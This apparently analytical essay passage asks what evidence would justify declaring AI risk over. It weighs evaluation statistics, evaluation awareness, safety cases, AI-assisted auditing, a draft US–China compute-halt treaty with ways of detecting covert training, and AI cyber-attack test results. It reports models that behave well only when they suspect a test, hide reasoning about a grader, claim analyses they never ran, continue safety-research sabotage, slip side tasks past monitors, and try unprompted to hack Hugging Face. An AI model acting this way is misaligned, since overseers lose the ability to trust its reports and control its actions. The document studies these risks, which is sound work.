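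The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do ten times the damage when it does is more dangerous overall.

The words are also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and later used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a system card whose summary had "low" where the main text had "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). This was a slip, but neither phrase has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much the difference matters. The July rating also concerned "significantly harmful outcomes", whereas the September one concerns catastrophic harm. Catastrophes are a narrower class of events and should be less likely,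 so the risk may have worsened more than the change from "very low" to "low" suggests, unless the summary is just worded more loosely.

A worse rating does not prove the earlier one was unreasonable. Suppose an assessor correctly puts a risk at 1 percent given the evidence available. New evidence might later raise the estimate to 5 percent or more, but the chance of this is at most one in five. If it were higher, the average of the assessor's possible future estimates would be above 1 percent, and the assessor should have started with a higher figure. One upward revision is therefore compatible with good judgement, though a long run of them would suggest overconfidence.

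An all-clear is harder to revise in this way. A developer that changes its rating can add safeguards before its next release. If governments had dismantled their inspectorates because of a "very low" rating in July, they would have had to rebuild them in September. Whoever gave the all-clear would need to state beforehand what evidence would make them withdraw it, and keep enough safeguards in place to act on that evidence.

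Outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release. In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside findings as consistent with its own conclusions, but those findings concern the model's ability to do AI research, so they don't independently confirm the alignment rating.

### What 10,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks drawn at random from real work, and the model does nothing misaligned in any of them. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could fail on up to 300 of them.

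Many of those failures might be trivial, such as an unrequested change to a file. But testing enough to rule out catastrophic failures is impractical. If a model performs a million tasks a day, a developer would need about 11 billion tests without a catastrophic failure to rule out a rate above one per decade. That is as many tasks as the model would perform in 30 years. Since tests alone can't establish such a low rate, developers also need to understand why the model behaves well.

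The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary work. If it instead recognises a share q of the n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other n(1 − q) tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound then becomes 3/(n(1 − q)).

| Share of 10,000 tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean record | Failures a day in a million tasks |
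|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 95% | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, an aligned model and a model that behaves well only under observation would produce the same perfect record, so running more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart.

Nobody knows q for any current model. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental OpenAI training run. In newer results that Anthropic published with the Opus 5 system card, UK AISI found that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 percent of unprompted trials and in 2.8 percent of trials that began with sabotage under way. UK AISI attributes these rates to new methods for making its tests realistic. Because these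 tests differ from those of 2025, we can't conclude that evaluation awareness has fallen by half.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI showed several models pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked them which was real. Opus 5 seldom mentions that it might be in a test, yet it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for guessing. The question told the model to look for a difference and gave it two records to compare, so the result doesn't mean that q is 95 percent, but it does mean that 9.8 percent can't safely stand in for q.

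Anthropic found similar signs inside the model using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. In one task, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would point out the overlap, but it did not do so in its final answer. During this task, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the instructions nor the written reasoning mentioned a grader. Anthropic mostly ran the tool on an early version of Opus 5 and on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the example shows that such unspoken reasoning can happen but not how often.

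Anthropic thinks it unlikely that evaluation awareness significantly undermined its assessment, partly because it built many of its tests from real software and real working sessions. UK AISI says it can't be confident that good results in its own tests reflect how the model behaves in use. Anthropic's judgement may be enough to decide whether to release one more model. The developer would need to show more before removing safeguards from all later models, namely that the tests look real even to a model that is trying to tell them from real use.

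### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is meant to explain why a system is safe, which test results alone don't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but researchers are still debating how to adapt them to frontier AI. Because a safety case sets out each step of its argument, a critic can attack a particular step instead of disputing a general impression.

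*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. Covering training makes the task much harder, because there is no finished model to test before training begins. The argument has to rest on earlier models, knowledge of the training method and the security of the place where training happens. But a safety case would be most useful at this stage, because much of the step hazard may arise in training.

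Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document behind the "low" rating, has roughly this form and divides its case into numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Another is that, if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. To support the first claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments training models in deliberately adversarial ways, details of the training process, and its alignment tests.

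Numbers would make such a case easier to judge. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely to prevent it" means 60 percent. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards fail would then be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. If developers released twelve such models in a year and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one was misaligned and its safeguards failed would be about 9 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and the risks are probably not independent, since models that share a training method probably share flaws. Still, a phrase that seems reassuring in one system card could be far too weak to support an all-clear covering many developers and years.

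A good safety case also includes the conditions under which its evidence would stop being valid. Anthropic does this for one part of its argument. It tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and says it could no longer trust its behavioural evidence about alignment if a model became too good at this. Under realistic conditions, Opus 5 succeeded in about 4 to 5 percent of attempts in one set of tests and in fewer than 1 percent in another.

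Anthropic used to argue that its models could not greatly accelerate AI research because they failed certain research tasks. Opus 5 passes the top human thresholds on all but two of those tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them and instead relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, along with measures of how fast the company's research is going. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that this amounts to judging by "vibes" and sees no sign that Anthropic is fixing it. Staff experience is evidence, but outsiders have difficulty checking it, and the staff work for the company that wants to release the model.

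Besides better scores, verified alignment would require the developer to give a number and a time period for each important claim, and independent inspectors to have enough access to test those claims themselves. Tests would also have to remain informative when a model suspects it is being tested, which probably requires a reliable way to examine its internal workings. Anthropic's tool for describing internal activity is a step towards the explanations MIRI asked for in 2017, but it provides only a selection of readings, and nobody has shown that it would catch every dangerous plan.

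### Handing safety work to AI

If people can't do all this checking quickly enough, AI systems might do it for them. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expects the first systems that can match human researchers to do much of the remaining safety work before far more capable systems arrive. A commenter on the essay wanted an exit plan, which could centre on the point at which people could trust AI systems to judge whether their successors were safe. Responsibility for deciding when the danger had ended would then pass from people to AI systems, though the danger itself would continue.

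Some evidence suggests that AI systems can be useful in this role. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible with them failing on up to about 26 percent of similar problems. The ten failures had also already been identified, whereas declaring the risk period over would depend on finding the ones nobody knew about, and mitigating a failure does not necessarily eliminate it.

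Anthropic already uses one of its models to help check another. Claude Mythos 5 scored Opus 5's behaviour during the audit and compared a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft omitted how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI systems and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the draft in response.

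Yet when UK AISI tested models on safety research where sabotage was already under way, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 13.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for Opus 5. This means that Mythos 5, which checked the evidence on Opus 5, needed checking too, and people will find that harder as the work becomes more difficult. The result doesn't show that Mythos 5 judged Opus 5 unfairly, because the tests deliberately began with misconduct and an ordinary review does not.

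The same tests show how poorly results can carry over from one model to the next. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in only 1.7 percent of cases, but its successor, Mythos 5, did so eight times as often a few months later. The earlier result was therefore poor grounds for trusting the Mythos line, and the very low figure for Opus 5 is equally poor grounds for trusting its successors. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its own case.

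Honest mistakes could do as much harm as sabotage. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior researchers, and that AI currently speeds up engineering more than research judgement. When the company reviewed Opus 5's training, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In one case, the model treated its answer to a puzzle as a guess in its private reasoning, but gave the user an analysis it had never carried out. If an AI did this when assessing its successor, people might accept an unsupported finding that the successor was safe.

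A constant hazard rate would be a problem even with a reliable AI reviewer. If each generation of AI had a 99 percent chance of correctly judging whether the next was safe, the chance of 20 correct judgements in a row would be only about 82 percent. People would therefore need evidence that each generation was a better judge than the one before, and would have to get some of it without relying on the systems they were judging.

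## The draft US–China halt agreement: showing that nobody is building dangerous AI in secret

Before declaring the acute risk period over, a body would need grounds for believing that no state or company was building dangerous AI in secret, as well as evidence about known systems. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, meant to provide those grounds. They wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses that need more study.

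### What the draft forbids

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the inspections.

The draft mainly limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the training run beforehand, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, the draft bans training, though the technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Some existing models were trained with more compute than this limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model,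 which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

The agreement would also require any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept at a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Those chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned training run would be impractical on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

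The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would still have to find a hidden project, but they would not then have to prove what it was for.

### Four conditions for lifting the halt

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest four conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and the world should have set up a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

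The paper discusses these conditions, but the treaty's articles do not include them. The articles give the agreement unlimited duration and let the Executive Council amend it by consensus. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier research agenda from the same team, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the test more briefly as "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think reaching it could take decades. Among the drawbacks they list is that a halt is not a complete strategy.

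The track record condition is hard to meet because the halt limits which systems researchers could use to build the record. They could study existing models, and the technical body could permit some larger training runs for safety work. But most of the record would come from systems far weaker than those it would be used to approve, and results for one generation of models have been a poor guide to the next.

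None of the four conditions requires evidence that no covert project exists, but such evidence still matters. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A government that wrongly suspected its rival of cheating might end the halt long before anyone had met the conditions.

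### Ways of finding hidden work

A state could hide forbidden training at a site it had declared or at one it never declared. For declared sites, the draft requires inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of some of the declared work to check that the results match. If the technical body still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect these measures to be enough, since a complete shutdown remains possible in the worst case.

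Power measurements can help distinguish training from ordinary use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a fast probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Inspectors are more likely to have a slower meter that covers a rack or a whole building. Such a meter can pick up the regular rhythm of training steps, but other periodic loads also set it off, and an operator can try to disguise the rhythm. The meter's practical value depends on how much the disguise burdens the operator. It also depends on the rate of false alarms. If 3 percent of innocent sites set off an alarm, a search of 1,000 sites with one cheat among them would produce about 30 false alarms and at most one real one.

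Undeclared sites are the harder problem, and the draft's first step towards finding them is to track chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make all high-bandwidth memory, that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Because there are so few producers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. The draft would halt production wherever this tracking was not possible.

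This would not account for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them but has matched only 15 percent to a particular building, in a search limited to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If a state gathered 1 percent of those in one place, and they were as fast as H100s, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

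Electricity use can also reveal a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site of that size on the public grid needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Inspectors could also visit places with a known reason to use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might power a large site without using the grid.

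States would also use their own spies, satellites and intercepted communications. Under the draft, they would share what they learn with the technical body. They would also be forbidden to hide anything from one another's satellites and sensors, so concealment would be a violation regardless of what was hidden.

When intelligence points to a suspect site, a member may ask for a challenge inspection. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence, but neither could count on inspecting the sites that worried it most.

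The remaining methods depend on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when several leave their jobs and disappear. However, the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and someone who works on a secret government project is unlikely to admit it in front of one of that government's officials.

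Whistleblowers may be more useful for that reason. The draft offers them anonymous channels and asylum for themselves and their families, and voids any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear safeguards system has no comparable protection. They also expect some people on a secret project to fear superintelligence, which would give them a motive to report the project.

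Other proposals use similar methods. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine satellite images and inspections with information from the suppliers of data-centre equipment. They warn that these methods would struggle to find an underwater data centre, or a project that spread its training over many small sites. But a very scattered network would need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also includes aerial and satellite surveillance, power monitoring, whistleblower protection and human intelligence. Two of the eight proposals have no measure for finding hidden sites.

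### How small a site has to be to disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection changes with the size of a site. The table combines their descriptions with Scher and colleagues' figures for how long each cluster would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Approximate power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Over 100 MW | Very large building and power lines |
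| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody has tried to hide. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one open-source study by Joshua Clymer, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

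Power records have similar weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much power, so a container of 100 chips would not stand out, even though those chips could exceed the treaty's training limit in four months.

A developer could break the limit without building anything dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger from present algorithms, to leave a margin. Two of the other proposals ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach that figure, and 100,000 would need four months. If danger begins nearer 10^27, inspectors have to find only sites that are quite hard to hide, but if it begins nearer 10^24, they have to find sites that look like any other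 building. Finding no violations therefore supports declaring the risk period over only when combined with an estimate of how much compute a dangerous system needs.

### What a clean search proves

Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists. If there is one, they have a 50 percent chance of finding it each year. After three years, they have found nothing.

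Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that fit this description, 200 contain a covert project. Inspectors find 100 of these projects in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, so 25 remain hidden. They also find nothing in the 800 worlds without a project. After three years without a discovery, inspectors should therefore put the probability of a covert project at about 3 percent (25 of 825).

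Now suppose that 30 percent of possible projects are invisible to every method the inspectors use, so 60 of the 200 projects stay hidden forever. The other 140 dwindle to an average of 17.5 after three years. That leaves 77.5 hidden projects among 877.5 quiet worlds, or about 9 percent. Even after a century, the 60 invisible projects would remain alongside the 800 innocent worlds, so the probability of a hidden project never falls below about 7 percent.

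Let p be the initial probability that a covert project exists, u the share of such projects that are undetectable, and d the yearly chance of finding a detectable one. A covert project stays hidden for n years with probability q = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)ⁿ. If none is found in n years, the probability that one exists is pq/(pq + 1 − p).

| Quiet years | All projects detectable | 30% of projects invisible |
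|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

After the first few years, more years of inspection barely lower the figure, and only a new detection method can lower it much further. To get below 1 percent from the same starting point, the inspectors would have to cut the share of secret projects they can't detect from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

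Adding detection methods helps only if they miss different projects. Three independent methods that each miss half of all projects would together miss one in eight, but if all three missed the same projects, they would together still miss half. A small cluster escapes satellites, power records and gossip all because it is small, and a project inside a military base may escape several methods because the base is closed to outsiders. Whistleblowers are valuable because even a closed base has people working inside it.

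The calculation also assumes that nobody starts a new project. If the chance of a new project were 2 percent a year, the probability would settle at about 2 percent even with no invisible projects, and inspections would have to continue indefinitely.

The starting figure of 20 percent is a judgement, and it depends partly on whether a government would gain by cheating. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It puts the chance that a covert project could stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at less than 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that such a project would not be worth starting. One reader objected that China might gain from signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. If governments reason that way,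 low odds of success won't deter them, and inspectors should start out more suspicious.

A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's compute, before allowing for detection. This is close to the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for. That many chips would be much easier to find in one place than spread across a thousand sites.

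### How nuclear inspectors word their findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has reported on this sort of search for decades. Each year it reports finding no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in a given state, and concludes from this that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion only for states that have accepted its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. For states with just a basic safeguards agreement, it concludes only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

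An AI inspectorate could follow both practices by reporting that it had found no indication of undeclared training above a stated size, and by making that claim only for countries where it had been free to inspect. Saying that nobody was building dangerous AI would go further than the nuclear wording or the arithmetic above allows.

The IAEA has also relied on outside help to search for undeclared nuclear activity. Scher and colleagues report that the agency has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. Yet it drew on intelligence from member states in its work on Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

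Nobody has a detection rate for secret AI development comparable to the one used for nuclear material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model of covert nuclear programmes on an IAEA target of about 90 percent for detecting significant diversions of material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment. The inference is doubtful, because noticing that material is missing from a known store is easier than finding an undeclared one. An AI inspectorate would make the same mistake if it used the 90 percent figure as its chance of finding undeclared AI projects.

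### Clusters that shrink every year

Nuclear inspectors have one large advantage over AI inspectors, because the uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut this compute to a third each year. To keep the same assurance, AI inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by the same factor each year.

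Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 H100s today. At that rate, it would need about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Soon after that, the number would drop below the 10,000 at which satellites are reliable, and after a little over four years it would be under 1,000. The treaty's limits would weaken at the same rate. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so a developer could train it without telling anyone. The monitoring limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years.

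More efficient chips would add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together with the threefold gain from algorithms, this would divide the power a project needs by nearly five each year, so a project that needed a 130-megawatt site would need less than 6 megawatts two years later.

This makes a quiet record weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the chance of detection stayed at 50 percent a year, so three quiet years reduced a 20 percent suspicion to 3 percent. If that chance instead fell from 50 to 30 and then to 10 percent as the sites shrank, the same three years would reduce the suspicion only to about 7 percent, even if no project were wholly invisible. Old searches also become less relevant, because inspectors who established that nobody had a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips have learned little about clusters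 of 4,000, which may be all a project needs three years later.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute can't last by itself. If training methods and chips kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, it would take more than twelve years, rather than two, before a project that needs 100,000 chips could be done with 10,000.

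But research is harder to monitor than chips. The authors admit that work on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few people with common hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The technical body would test models from the training runs it monitors, so it would notice if models trained with the same compute kept getting better, but it would miss a discovery that someone kept secret.

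### Surveillance, secrets and states outside the agreement

The draft would have governments track chips, interview scientists and forbid some lines of research, and Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. They add that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit the abuse. This reply is persuasive if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less so once the danger has passed, when the surveillance would still exist and preventing a race would no longer justify it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad and lasting political order under a halt as medium, though they rate its other main risks as low. Since nobody can prove that there are no covert projects, a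 government that wanted to keep these powers could always argue that it still needed them.

Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets. Under the draft, inspectors review code and data at the training site and may not take storage devices away. More sensitive sites can have automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These rules protect secrets from thieves and rival companies better than from the two leading powers, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A third country would have to accept that both would see its declarations and inspection results. If that led it to refuse full access, inspectors could not fully check what it was doing, even if it had nothing to hide.

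Some states may never join. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly everyone, partly because only members could buy AI chips from one another. The draft relies on export controls and sanctions against states that stay out, and it permits sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it withdrew. They consider even one superintelligence outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so matching the nuclear treaty's success rate would not be enough.

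The evidence would be weakest in those countries. Inspectors would have no right to enter, and the draft encourages members to search for dangerous AI work there but does not oblige them to. Satellites might show that a non-member had no large data centre. To check for smaller ones, the coalition would depend on spies, defectors and its records of where the chips had gone.

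## Cyber defence in 2026: whether protection can keep ahead of attack

Since inspectors can't rule out every hidden project, people may also need defences that hold against whatever such a project builds. The strategy of defensive acceleration aims to provide these defences by pushing protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones. It draws on differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against.

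This approach would delay a dangerous technology only until defences against it were in place. Convergence Analysis suggests that governments fund defensive research, reward companies that do it, and prohibit some offensive technologies outright.

The acute risk period ends only if defence stays ahead of attack. Cybersecurity is a good field for testing whether it can, because researchers can repeat the same attack on the same network with each new AI model.

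### Attack capabilities since April 2026

UK AISI rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of task that models can complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Doubling every 4.7 months makes the tasks almost six times as long after a year, compared with nearly three times as long at the earlier estimate.

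Two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI can't say precisely how much better, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, none of which would take an expert more than 12 hours. It also doesn't know whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Testing a model on separate tasks doesn't show whether it can carry out a whole attack, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all 10. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. With so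 few attempts, if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second range that no model had solved before, so the improvement was probably real.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the models started with access to them. The results therefore show how fast attacks are improving, but provide little evidence about whether good defences could keep up.

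### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. A model started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

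In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in November. Twelve successes in a row imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level used in the 3/n rule. The median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

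GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, failed to break through the network's defences every time. If UK AISI had tested only Sol, the defences would have had a perfect record, even though Astra broke through them in every completed run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to alarms, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation,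 or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Other conditions made the test harder than real life. UK AISI gave the models no human help and thinks that help, better tools or a bigger budget could improve their results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. The models have beaten good defences that nobody was actively operating, but it is not yet known whether they would beat a security team that was fighting back. UK AISI has said it is working on test ranges with active defences.

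### The defenders' window

A developer that runs a powerful model on its own computers can watch for misuse and ban users. These controls stop working once an open-weight model is equally capable, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The defenders' window is the time between a capability appearing in restricted models and appearing in open-weight ones. During that time, defenders with access to the restricted models can look for security flaws and fix them.

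In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate may understate how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags in long attacks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release.

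The length of the window also depends on what counts as having a capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them.

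An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a high success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 10, twenty independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Each failure might alert the victim, but an attacker could pick a different victim each time. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the restricted models they came closest to matching.

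Haigh puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Counted from Astra's release on 3 September, the lag would end between early January and early March. The restricted models will have improved in the meantime. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven. Defenders would therefore face new attacks before they had finished preparing for the previous ones.

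The window also does not protect against restricted models that escape their developers' control. In July, OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing the attack. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, so keeping such models from the public would also deprive some defenders of a useful tool.

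### The Brotli flaw

The window is long enough only if defenders can find a flaw, fix it, release the fix and get people to install it in that time. A flaw in Brotli, a free Google library that compresses data for much of the web, shows how long the later stages can take.

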